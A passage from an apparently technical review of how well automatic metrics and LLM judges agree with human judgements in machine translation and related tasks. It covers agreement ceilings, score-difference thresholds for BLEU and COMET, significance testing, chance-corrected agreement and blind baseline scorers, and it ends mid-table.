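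This matters for strong systems because their outputs are often close in quality, so people are more likely to disagree about them. A test that keeps only unanimous verdicts may discard most of the comparisons that matter to someone choosing between two strong systems. It seems better to report results at several levels of consensus, as HATS does. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also recommends accounting for human uncertainty, because a single overall correlation can hide a judge's errors.

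### Ten annotators and an LLM judge

*Hy-MT3* compares TransRubric, Tencent's LLM judge, directly with human annotators. Ten professional annotators scored three translations of each of 217 texts, some from Chinese to English and others from English to Chinese. Each text gives three pairs of translations to compare, for a total of 651 pairs.

The TransRubric judge put 59.9% of the pairs in the same order as the gold standard, the scores that Tencent treated as correct. The ten annotators averaged 54.7%, and only three of them beat TransRubric. Its exact rank means little, because it matched just one pair fewer than the third-best annotator and nine fewer than the best. It matched about 34 more pairs than the average annotator.

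Translation experts revised the ten annotators' scores, and Tencent averaged the revised scores to make the gold standard. Tencent acknowledges that this may favour the annotators, because each contributed to the scores they were tested against. But averaging also favours a judge that predicts the typical opinion, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

The annotators' 54.7% is also oddly low. If ten people scored translations at random, each would still agree with the group's average on about 60% of pairs, leaving ties aside, because their own scores make up a tenth of that average. Either the experts changed the scores a great deal, or ties counted against the annotators, who may often have given two translations the same round number. In both cases, 54.7% is a poor estimate of how well people judge translations, and beating it is weak evidence that TransRubric judges them better.

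Tencent also presents TransRubric as more stable than people, but it compares two different kinds of variation. When TransRubric scored the same translation ten times, the standard deviation of its scores averaged 3.3 points. The standard deviation across the ten annotators averaged 15.6, but that includes differences in how harshly they score. A harsh annotator and a lenient one can give very different scores and still prefer the same translation. A fair comparison would need each annotator to score the same translations repeatedly.

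Even a fair comparison of stability would not show which judge was more accurate. A program that scored translations by length would give the same scores every time, but they would be useless. TransRubric's small variation means that another run would probably give similar scores, with mostly the same mistakes.

### Reliable annotators who measure something else

People can also agree with each other without measuring what a researcher wants to measure. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found an extreme case in SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated every summary for qualities such as coherence and relevance.

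Narayanan had language models of different sizes rate the same summaries. The largest model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd workers'. Larger models generally agreed more with the experts, but agreement with the crowd workers stayed near zero at every size.

Each crowd worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they weren't clicking at random. Their ratings varied partly with the news article, but the system that summarised it explained only about 1% of the variation, no more than chance would produce. For the experts, the system explained 18–34%. Correcting for random disagreement between the crowd workers would therefore not make their ratings useful for ranking systems.

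This doesn't prove that the experts were right, and their rating procedure may have inflated their agreement. They rated the summaries twice, and the second time they could see each other's earlier scores. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the first round, they agreed less than the crowd workers, who rated once and independently and reached 0.49.

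A ceiling based on human agreement applies only to the annotators and procedure used to measure it. For example, letting annotators see each other's scores can raise the ceiling without making their judgements any better.

### Can a metric replace an annotator?

Because people agree with each other much more on some tasks than on others, no single percentage can show that a metric is good enough to replace a person. Agreement of 65% between a metric and people would be poor on a task where people nearly always agree, but impressive on one where they agree 55% of the time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares the LLM with the individual annotators.

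At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the LLM or that person agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both. The LLM beats the person if

share of items where the LLM does at least as well > share where the person does at least as well − ε

and the result is statistically significant. The allowance ε reflects the LLM's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most. The LLM passes if it beats at least half the people. It can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

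If there are three annotators and 70% of people prefer A, an LLM that always chose A would do at least as well as the left-out person on 97% of items, while the person would do at least as well as the LLM on 85%. With enough items, the LLM would pass the test even without an allowance. Calderon and colleagues prove more generally that the best possible judge under their test always predicts the majority label or, for numerical ratings, the average. An LLM does well on this test by giving typical answers, which is useful if the aim is one label per item, but not if minority opinions matter.

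The test covered six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. But with a plain prompt, no model passed on SummEval's expert ratings or on MT-Bench, where people compared chatbot conversations.

Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could misuse the test by choosing weak annotators for the LLM to beat. They want anyone who uses the test to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed.

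Several of the same researchers have since developed a version that doesn't require the same people to label every item. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), Omar, Dror and colleagues repeatedly draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the LLM's label, and measure whether agreement within the group falls. Their measure of agreement corrects for chance, which a later section explains. By default, the LLM passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error.

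Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Choosing the best of five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 47%, though that figure is probably slightly too high because the best method was chosen after the results were known. They caution that an LLM can pass while failing to represent a smaller group of annotators, and that the test means little when people barely agree with each other.

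Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, look for judges that resemble people rather than merely agree with them. They asked 54 language models to mark 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right, and compared the marks with those of three trained annotators. A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average, and 36 models achieved this. The researchers then calculated each model's average agreement with the three people, again corrected for chance, and expressed it as

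z = (model's agreement − average human agreement) / standard deviation of human agreement

Han and colleagues counted 27 models as passing. They called 23 of these human-like because their z was between −1 and 1. They called the other four "super-consistent" because their z was above 1, meaning that these models agreed with the people unusually well.

The thresholds are fragile because three annotators give only three pairs of people from which to estimate how much human agreement varies. The human average also changes depending on which model is added to the group. This is why GPT-4.1, with an agreement of 0.792, scored above the human average even though the three people averaged 0.801 on their own.

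Han and colleagues offer two explanations for the super-consistent models. The models may identify the correct mark more reliably than any one person, or they may ignore subtleties that lead people to disagree. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that always gives the most common answer will agree with people unusually well whether or not the minority has good reason to disagree.

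### Human parity in translation

Translation metrics have outranked human annotators in some tests. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) used WMT data from 2020 to 2024 in which several people had judged the same translations. They treated one set of expert error annotations as correct, then ranked the metrics and the other human judgements together by how well they matched that set. To avoid inflating the human results, they kept only segments for which no annotator had contributed to more than one set.

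In the 2020 English-to-German data, the best human set ordered systems with a soft pairwise accuracy of 96.5%, while the best metric, a version of the neural BLEURT, reached 86.8%. In the 2024 English-to-Spanish data, the human set scored 80.1% and two metrics scored about 86%. On individual translations, the human set reached 63.8% and the best metric 69.2%.

The 2020 annotators used the same error-marking method as the gold standard, but the 2024 annotators used a different one. The apparent rapid progress may therefore mean that the metric was better than the 2024 annotators, or only that its scoring was closer to the gold standard's. However, even among annotators who used the gold standard's method, only those in the 2020 data consistently ranked at the top.

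Proietti and colleagues consider it premature to claim that metrics have reached human parity. They point out that the measure for individual translations may favour metrics because metrics produce finely graded scores, while people use a few coarse values. Some of the human annotations may also be poor. In the 2023 English-to-German data, most sets of human annotations did not rank systems significantly better than simple metrics such as BLEU. That test had only 145 segments, so the estimates were also uncertain.

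The translations may also have been too easy to judge. One metric that assessed only fluency ranked systems as well as a set of human annotations did, and it did better on individual translations. The metric is unlikely to have matched human ability, because it could not tell whether a fluent sentence meant the same as the original.

Proietti and colleagues also worry about what a metric learns from its training data. One team achieved exceptionally high agreement by training its metric to match the people who had produced the gold standard. A second human annotator has no such chance to learn the first one's habits. Proietti and colleagues recommend harder texts, subjects outside the metrics' training data, and several judgements of each translation. In a doctoral thesis, Proietti (2026) has since built harder benchmarks that leave room for metrics to improve. The thesis also presents a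 method that compares two translations directly and is more accurate when both are good.

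## How large must a score difference be before people see it?

Suppose a developer changes a translation system, its BLEU score rises by one point, and the developer has to decide whether to keep the change before anyone has read the new translations. The developer needs to know how often people prefer the higher-scoring system when the difference is about one point. Overall pairwise accuracy is little help, because it averages over pairs of systems with large score differences and pairs with tiny ones.

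### Two kinds of mistake

A false acceptance is a change that the developer keeps because the score rose, although people see no improvement or prefer the old version. A missed improvement is a change that people would have welcomed, but that the developer drops because the score rose too little or fell. Demanding a larger rise prevents some false acceptances at the cost of more missed improvements. (Statisticians call these type I and type II errors, but Mathur and colleagues use the labels one way round in their abstract and the other way round in their analysis, so plain names are safer.)

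Mathur and colleagues looked for both mistakes in WMT's 2019 results, which contain 1,362 pairs of systems translating between the same languages. For each pair, they tested whether the differences in human scores and in BLEU were statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely (by the usual cut-off, less than 5% of the time) produce a difference that large between two equally good systems.

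| BLEU difference | Human scores for the same pairs |
|---|---|
| Not significant | Significantly different in about half the pairs |
| Significant, but under 3 points | Not significantly different in more than half |
| 3 to 5 points | Not significantly different in about a quarter |

A reviewer would therefore have to demand a very large gain in BLEU to keep false acceptances out of a journal, while a developer who wanted to lose no good ideas would have to accept gains too small to be significant. The metrics chrF and ESIM made fewer mistakes than BLEU. But more than half of each metric's mistakes were common to all five metrics in the comparison, so checking a result with a second metric protects less than it might seem to.

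*Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Agrawal, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives exact counts for nearly the same data, but doesn't break them down by size of score difference. It leaves out the outlier systems, which reduces the number of pairs to 1,152.

| | Human difference significant (885 pairs) | Human difference not significant (267 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU significantly higher for the system with the better human score | 768 | 126 |
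| BLEU significantly higher for the other system | 37 | 71 |
| BLEU difference not significant | 80 | 70 |

BLEU differed significantly in 1,002 of these pairs. Always accepting the higher-scoring system would have led to a false acceptance in 234 of them (23%). BLEU also failed to identify the better system in 117 of the 885 pairs that people could separate (13%).

Agrawal and colleagues ran the same count for a version of Prism, a metric that scores a translation by the probability a large translation model assigns to it. Prism gave significant differences more often than BLEU. It failed to identify the better system in only 107 pairs, but false acceptances rose to 290, or 27% of its significant differences.

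Some of the systems paired in the right-hand column probably do differ in quality, but by too little for the available human ratings to detect. In 197 of these pairs, BLEU gave one system a significantly higher score, and that system also had the better human score 64% of the time. If the human order were pure chance, the figure should be close to 50%. Some false acceptances may therefore be real improvements.

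Reiter (2020), in *Small differences in BLEU are meaningless*, turned the results of Mathur and colleagues into a rule of thumb. With a BLEU difference of one or two points, people prefer the higher-scoring system about 50% of the time, and in most of the other cases they see no clear difference rather than preferring the lower-scoring system. With three to five points, they prefer the higher-scoring system about 75% of the time. Reiter guessed from the graphs that reaching 95% would take a difference of about ten points.

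A reader of Reiter's post objected that small improvements add up. Each new version of a system may be too close to the previous one for anyone to prove it better, even though the last version is plainly better than the first. If researchers demanded proof at every step, they might discard useful ideas. Reiter replied that a researcher who wants to claim a slight improvement should run a human evaluation sensitive enough to detect it. That answers the objection for published claims, but a developer who tries dozens of changes a week can't have people evaluate them all.

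### What 3,344 comparisons showed

Kocmi and colleagues published a much larger dataset in 2021, with 2.3 million human ratings of sentences translated by 4,380 systems in 232 translation directions. Many of the 3,344 pairs of systems compare a new version of a Microsoft system with an older one, and others compare a Microsoft system with a competitor's. In nearly half the pairs, the ratings were not enough to separate the two systems.

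The table gives each metric's pairwise accuracy over all the pairs, then over the pairs that people could separate. It splits the second group into pairs with a modest human difference (significant at the 5% level but not at 0.1%) and pairs with a clear one (significant at 0.1%). COMET-src is a version of COMET that needs no reference, and Prism is run with a reference here.

| Metric | All pairs (3,344) | Pairs people separated (1,717) | Modest differences (541) | Clear differences (1,176) |
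|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% | 90.6% | 99.2% |
| COMET-src | 83.2% | 95.3% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| Prism | 80.6% | 94.5% | 86.3% | 98.3% |
| BLEURT | 80.0% | 93.8% | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| ESIM | 78.7% | 92.9% | 82.8% | 97.5% |
| BERTScore | 78.3% | 92.2% | 81.0% | 97.4% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% | 74.3% | 94.6% |

Removing the pairs that people could not tell apart raises both COMET's and BLEU's agreement with the human order by about 13 points. By subtraction, COMET matched the human order on about 70% of the 1,627 removed pairs, and BLEU on about 60%. As in the WMT data, the human order in these pairs seems to be more than noise.

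The higher figures are of limited use to someone choosing between two strong systems. COMET's 96.5% applies only to pairs that human judges have already told apart, and someone who has their verdict doesn't need the metric. For a pair that people haven't judged, the 83.4% is more relevant, but it may still be too high if the two systems are unusually close.

The system that people judged worse had the higher BLEU score in 203 of the 1,717 pairs that people could tell apart. The median BLEU difference in those 203 pairs was 1.3 points, which is large enough that many researchers would have published it as an improvement.

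Missed improvements are harder to count, because developers rarely ask people to read the output of a system they have already dropped. Kocmi and colleagues found indirect evidence of missed improvements at Microsoft, where developers had used BLEU to decide which new versions deserved a human evaluation. Among successive in-house versions that people could tell apart, BLEU picked the better one 99.4% of the time, more often than any other metric. On comparisons with outside systems, which had not been selected using BLEU, it was right 90.7% of the time, against 98.4% for COMET.

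BLEU probably did so well on the in-house versions because annotators never saw the versions with lower BLEU scores, some of which may have translated better. Another possible explanation is that the versions they did see were easy to tell apart, since nearly every metric scored above 95% on them. Only human ratings of the rejected versions could show which explanation is right.

### Converting a difference into an expected accuracy

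Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, extended the Microsoft collection to 6,530 pairs and used it to estimate what a given score difference is worth. For each size of difference, they took the 300 pairs closest to it and calculated how often the metric and the human scores put the two systems in the same order. They then drew a smooth curve through the results:

expected accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−b × difference))

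Here a is the highest accuracy the metric can reach, however large the score difference, and b controls how quickly accuracy rises towards a as the difference grows. The table gives the difference each metric needs for four levels of expected accuracy. Scores for the trained metrics are multiplied by 100, so a COMET-22 difference of 0.56 means a rise from, say, 0.8500 to 0.8556.

| Metric | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
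|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | never |
| chrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.07 | 1.73 |
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.99 |

A gain of two BLEU points, for example, is about as trustworthy as a gain of half a COMET-22 point. The published thresholds for BLEU fit the curve a / (1 + e^(−bx)), where x is the score difference, a is about 0.89 and b is about 0.94. The expected accuracy for a two-point gain is then 0.89 / (1 + e^(−1.88)), or 77%. A COMET-22 difference of 0.45 corresponds to 75% accuracy and a difference of 0.56 to 80%, so 77% falls at about 0.5.

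This 77% is compatible with the WMT finding that BLEU gains under three points correspond to a real improvement only about half the time, because the two figures count different things. Expected accuracy counts a metric as correct when it matches the human order, even if the human scores are almost equal, whereas Mathur and colleagues required a significant human difference. Neither figure means that a reader would notice the improvement in a single translation. "People see a difference" here means only that their ratings differ on average over hundreds of sentences.

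The curve is also only an approximation. Kocmi and colleagues chose its shape because it looked right, and at a score difference of zero it puts BLEU's accuracy below 45%, although guessing would achieve 50%. The smallest thresholds are therefore not very reliable.

The 77% is an average over two situations. A gain of two BLEU points matched the human order about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built the two systems. Two versions of one system tend to word their translations alike, so a change in overlap with the reference is more likely to come from a change in quality. Unrelated systems can differ in overlap just because they have different styles. COMETKiwi-22 worked well in both situations, but Kocmi and colleagues advise never using BLEU or chrF to compare unrelated systems. Almost all the comparisons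 in a ranking of the best systems from different companies are between unrelated systems.

### Why a significance test does not settle it

Researchers often defend a small gain by showing that it is statistically significant. For a metric that averages segment scores, a common test divides the average difference between the two systems by its standard error:

t = average difference / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences on individual segments and n is the number of segments. With a large test set, a difference is significant at the 5% level if t is above about 2 or below about −2. Because t moves further from zero as n grows, a large enough test set can make almost any difference significant.

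Suppose one system scores 0.10 COMET-22 points higher than another, a difference with an expected accuracy of 55%, and suppose s is 5 points (an invented figure).

| Segments | Standard error | t | p-value | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.158 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 55% |
| 100,000 | 0.016 | 6.3 | below 0.000001 | 55% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems had the same average score. With 100,000 segments it is tiny, so the developer can be confident that COMET-22 would give the same system the higher score on more text of the same kind. The p-value does not measure whether people would also prefer that system. If COMET-22 scores one system's style slightly too high, a larger test set measures that bias more precisely but does not remove it.

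Kocmi and colleagues drew test sets of increasing size from WMT's 2023 data and used COMETKiwi-22 to score three pairs of real systems. As the test sets grew, the average difference between the systems in each pair stayed roughly constant, while the p-value fell steadily.

Significance tests are still useful, because a score difference on a small test set may depend on which sentences happen to be in it. In the 2021 data, Kocmi and colleagues found that ignoring pairs with no significant metric difference raised COMET's accuracy from 83.4% to 95.1% and BLEU's from 74.6% to 83.4%. But it also meant missing more improvements, because people had seen a significant difference in 204 of the pairs ignored for COMET and 378 of those ignored for BLEU. These were 12% and 22% of all the pairs that people could separate.

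Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of significance in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, the report on WMT's 2024 metrics competition. They estimated how large a metric difference between two systems must be for an 80% chance that it is itself significant, and how large it must be for an 80% chance that professional error annotations (MQM) of the same systems differ significantly. For both estimates, they fitted a curve that never falls as the metric difference grows. COMET-22 scores are again multiplied by 100.

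| Language pair | BLEU: metric difference significant | BLEU: human difference significant | COMET-22: metric difference significant | COMET-22: human difference significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.97 | 5.4 | 0.43 | 1.8 |
| English to Spanish | 0.93 | 11 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 0.89 | 1.4 | 0.46 | 2.1 |

For English to German, a BLEU difference of 0.97 is probably significant, but the difference must be more than five times as large before people's judgements probably differ too. A difference of 0.97 corresponds to an expected accuracy of about 63% on the curve from *Navigating the Metrics Maze*. The true figure for WMT is probably lower, because most of the competing systems are unrelated.

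The human thresholds aren't fixed either, because they depend on how many segments people annotated, which was 486 for English to German. With ten times as many, smaller differences in quality would have been significant and the 5.4 would probably have fallen. The method also checks only whether people saw a difference, not whether they preferred the same system as the metric, a weakness Kocmi and colleagues pointed out in an earlier study that used it.

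Freitag and colleagues note that their metric-significance thresholds for COMET-22, 0.43 to 0.55, are close to the 0.56 that gives 80% expected accuracy, but add that the percentages behind the two kinds of threshold are not directly comparable. The similarity is probably a coincidence of test-set size, since a larger test set would lower the significance thresholds but not the 0.56.

### Code and graphic design

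Researchers also use BLEU and similar metrics to score code and text about code. Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021), in *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks*, used 226 human annotators to study short descriptions of what a piece of code does. Differences of less than two points did not reliably correspond to better descriptions on any metric. Between two and five points, chrF and a related metric, METEOR, were reliable, but BLEU calculated over the whole test set was not.

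Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, asked people to judge generated programs and compared their judgements with six metrics. For single lines of Python, a difference of less than five points on any of the metrics was too small to identify the better model with 95% certainty. For code that implements cards in a computer game, two points were enough. The card programs all follow much the same template, which may be why a smaller difference sufficed. A threshold from one kind of code does not carry over to another.

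*AesCode* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to score the visual design of slides, posters and dashboards that models had written code for. The judge, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images), answers an average of about 36 yes-or-no questions about each finished page's content, layout and style. The visual score is the share of good answers, averaged over those three aspects. To develop the questions, the researchers had annotators rank pairs of pages, then revised them until the scores were more than 90% consistent with the human rankings on a set of 50 prompts. They then applied the procedure unchanged to 300 new prompts.

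Given only written prompts, GPT-5.5 had a visual score of 66.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 had 65.5. One question is worth roughly 2.8 points on a single page, so the 1.2-point difference between the models is less than half a question per page. The 90% consistency does not show that people would see this difference, because the 90% may come mostly from pairs of pages that differ much more. Gao and colleagues also worked towards 90% as a target on their development set, so it is a poor estimate of agreement on new pages. They report strong agreement between the final benchmark and people's pairwise choices, but interpreting a 1.2-point gap requires the agreement rate for gaps of about that size.

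### Do old thresholds fit current systems?

Range restriction, which lowers a metric's correlation among strong systems, should also raise its thresholds. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose the metric difference g between two systems equals their true difference in quality plus an error. Suppose also that true differences and errors both follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations T and E. The probability that the higher-scoring system is really better is then

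Φ(gT / (E√(T² + E²)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Let E be one point throughout, so that the metric itself never gets worse.

| Spread of true differences (T) | Chance that a one-point lead is right | Lead needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 76% | 1.2 points |
| 0.5 points | 67% | 1.9 points |
| 0.25 points | 60% | 3.5 points |

When systems differ little in true quality, a one-point lead is more likely to be mostly error. A threshold calibrated on systems of mixed quality will therefore make people overconfident about score differences between the strongest ones.

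The Microsoft data fit this pattern, though they don't prove it. COMETKiwi-22's accuracy fell from 84.3% in the comparisons from 2019 to 2021 to 74.5% in those from 2022 and 2023, and BLEU's fell from 73.9% to 61.3%. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the newer systems may be closer in quality, but the later data also cover more subjects and use a different rating method. Almost none of the systems in either period were large language models, which now produce much of the best translation.

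The general pattern held when the thresholds were applied to 1,414 pairs from the WMT competitions of 2022 and 2023, but COMET-22 did better than predicted and an older COMET metric that needs no reference did much worse. The study had too little data to check whether a rise from 20 to 21 BLEU for a weak system means the same as a rise from 60 to 61 for a strong one.

The 2024 WMT competition included many large language models, among them GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, and Freitag and colleagues found no sign that trained metrics had stopped working on them. The COMET-22 difference at which a difference in human scores became probable was fairly steady across the three language pairs, at 1.7 to 2.1 points, while the BLEU threshold ranged from 1.4 to 11. For GEMBA-ESA, an LLM judge that scores translations out of 100, the threshold ranged from 1.5 to 4.8 points.

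These thresholds are newer but less reliable. Freitag and colleagues checked them by leaving out one system at a time, recalculating the threshold, and measuring how often a metric difference above it came with a significant difference in human scores for the omitted system. Depending on the system, this rate ranged from 50% to 100% for COMET-22 in English to German and from 0% to 100% for BLEU in English to Spanish.

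No threshold applies if the developers used the same metric to train a system or select its outputs, because the score can then rise without an improvement in quality. Otherwise, a team could recalibrate the metric on current systems, but this takes a lot of human evaluation. Each point on the 2024 Microsoft curve uses 300 system pairs, while WMT's 2024 competition had fewer than 200 system pairs for each of these three language pairs.

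## Could a random or blind scorer do as well?

A scorer can sometimes agree with people without measuring quality at all. When people have to choose between two outputs, a coin toss matches their choice half the time, so an accuracy of 60% is only ten percentage points better than guessing.

Ties change that baseline. Suppose people judge a share t of the pairs to be ties, and the test counts a correctly predicted tie as a correct answer. A scorer that calls every pair a tie has an accuracy of t, while one that picks every winner by coin toss has an expected accuracy of (1 − t)/2. The coin toss is more accurate with 20% ties (40% against 20%), but calling every pair a tie is more accurate with 60% ties (60% against 20%).

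A blind scorer can also agree with people often when they give most answers the same label, whether good or bad. If people call 90 answers out of 100 good, a scorer that calls every answer good agrees with them 90% of the time.

### Perfect rankings of three systems

At the system level, luck matters most when there are few systems. There are n! possible orders of n systems (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so a random scorer reproduces the human order with probability 1/n!. If researchers try 20 independent random scorers, the chance that at least one of them looks perfect is

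1 − (1 − 1/n!)²⁰

| Systems | Chance that one random scorer is perfect | Chance that at least one of 20 is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 6 | 97% |
| 4 | 1 in 24 | 57% |
| 5 | 1 in 120 | 15% |
| 6 | 1 in 720 | 3% |

Real metrics do not score systems at random, and many are similar and tend to succeed or fail together. Even so, a perfect ranking of three systems is weak evidence that a metric works.

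In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) had native speakers rate 50 sentences translated from English by GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared the human and metric rankings using Spearman's correlation. For BLEU, they report 1.00 in Fongbe and 0.50 in Hausa, and conclude that the reliability of metrics depends on the language. With three systems and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random scorer would get at least 0.5 half the time.

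The paper reports a rank correlation of 1.00 between BLEU and human judgements for Fongbe, but its own rankings give 0.5, the same as in Hausa. People ranked Gemini first, then GPT-4o, then Claude, while BLEU swapped GPT-4o and Claude. The paper also marks the 1.00 as significant at the 5% level, but three systems can be ordered in only six ways, so the smallest p-value an exact test can produce is 1/6, or 17%.

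The languages still differ. In Fongbe, BLEU swapped two systems that people rated almost equally bad, at 1.05 and 1.03 out of 5. In Hausa, it wrongly ranked Claude (4.19) first, ahead of GPT-4o (4.46). But this comparison rests on one pair of systems in each language, and Adjovi and colleagues caution that the Fongbe result may only reflect Gemini's clear lead, with a rating of 2.20.

*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 metrics on six Indian languages, with three systems for each task. At the system level, 21 of the metrics had a perfect Kendall's tau of 1.00 overall, which the researchers took as a sign of reliability. Random scoring would give about five of the 29 metrics a perfect tau on one task, so if the metrics were independent, luck alone would be a poor explanation for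 21. But they all scored the same outputs, and many work in similar ways. If one common feature, such as closeness to the reference, happened to put the three systems in the right order, most of the metrics would be right together.

Two of the 21 perfect metrics, LASER and MoverScore, had segment-level correlations with human ratings of only about 0.09. They may still rank systems well, because averaging over hundreds of outputs can reveal a weak signal, but three systems are too few to tell. Resampling the sentences, which the next section covers, wouldn't help because it adds no systems.

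### Cohen's kappa

For labels such as "good" and "bad", the usual correction for chance is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each rater used each label as often as they actually did, but assigned the labels at random. Here are invented labels for 100 answers.

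| | Person: good | Person: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: good | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge: bad | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the person agree on 84 answers. By chance, both would say "good" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "bad" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If each had called half the answers good and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68.

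Some researchers consider this drop unfair to a judge that agrees with people almost all the time. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets deliberately contain mostly one label. On one set of 50 items, raw agreement was 98%. If a person gives 50 items the same label and the judge differs on one, kappa is exactly 0. The judge may still be excellent, but the sample contains no items with the other label to test it on.

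The paper reports two alternatives to kappa, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For two labels, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus one, so it assumes 50% chance agreement whatever the labels are. AC1 uses the kappa formula but sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the two raters' average share of "good" labels. Neither is much use for detecting a blind scorer when the labels are uneven. In the example above, PABAK is 0.68 and AC1 is 0.80, but a judge that called all 100 answers good without reading them would get higher values, 0.80 and 0.89, while its kappa would be 0.

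Kappa can be well below raw agreement even when labels are evenly balanced. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, mentions a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes such gaps to one dominant label. But those figures imply chance agreement of about 51%, which is what two evenly balanced labels would produce.

### Twenty-one LLM judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 LLM judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the models' reasoning turned off or restricted where possible. MT-Bench contains experts' preferences between chatbot answers, JudgeBench has pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

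| Benchmark | Comparisons | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 78.8–85.1% | 0.376–0.511 | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 64.5–96.4% | 0.271–0.875 | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 82.9–95.6% | 0.616–0.898 | 10.2 points |

Norman and colleagues emphasise that kappa was lower than raw agreement for every judge on every benchmark. It had to be, if both use the same items, because with p for observed and c for chance agreement,

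raw agreement − κ = c(1 − p) / (1 − c)

Raw agreement is higher than chance-corrected agreement whenever chance agreement is above zero and the judge makes any mistakes. With two balanced labels, the gap equals the judge's error rate. So the gap is small on RewardBench largely because the judges made few mistakes there.

The MT-Bench gap is too large for this explanation. MT-Bench allows ties, and Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third. A raw agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, much of the 38.6 points comes from the judges' difficulty with ties and not from the correction for chance. A kappa of 0.48 would correspond to about 65% agreement over all the comparisons. (Norman and colleagues also write that balanced labels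 raise chance agreement, but they lower it, as the example with 100 answers shows.)

RewardBench's standard setup would have caused a more serious error. It puts every chosen answer first, so the correct label is always "A". Observed and chance agreement then both equal the share of times the judge picks A, so kappa is 0 for every judge, however accurate. Randomising the order of the answers produced the usable kappa values in the table.

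Norman and colleagues also ran judges several times on the same items, and with the answers in both orders. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable without reading anything. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time. It was also the most biased by position, with one position winning about 69% of the comparisons instead of half. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a split of about 62% to 38%.

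### Scoring translations without the necessary information

*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduces blind scorers, called sentinel metrics, to look for faults in WMT's tests. One is given only the source text and another only the reference, so neither has any information about the translation it scores. A third is given only the translation, so it can score fluency but not whether the translation keeps the source's meaning. Perrella and colleagues trained all three from the same pretrained language model to predict human scores from WMT's 2017–2022 competitions.

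They added these scorers to WMT's 2023 metrics competition. The table gives the ranks of these scorers and some real metrics by Pearson's correlation on Chinese-to-English segments. GEMBA-MQM is GPT-4 prompted to find errors. Scorers share a rank if their results don't differ significantly.

| Scorer | All translations pooled | Only translations of the same source compared |
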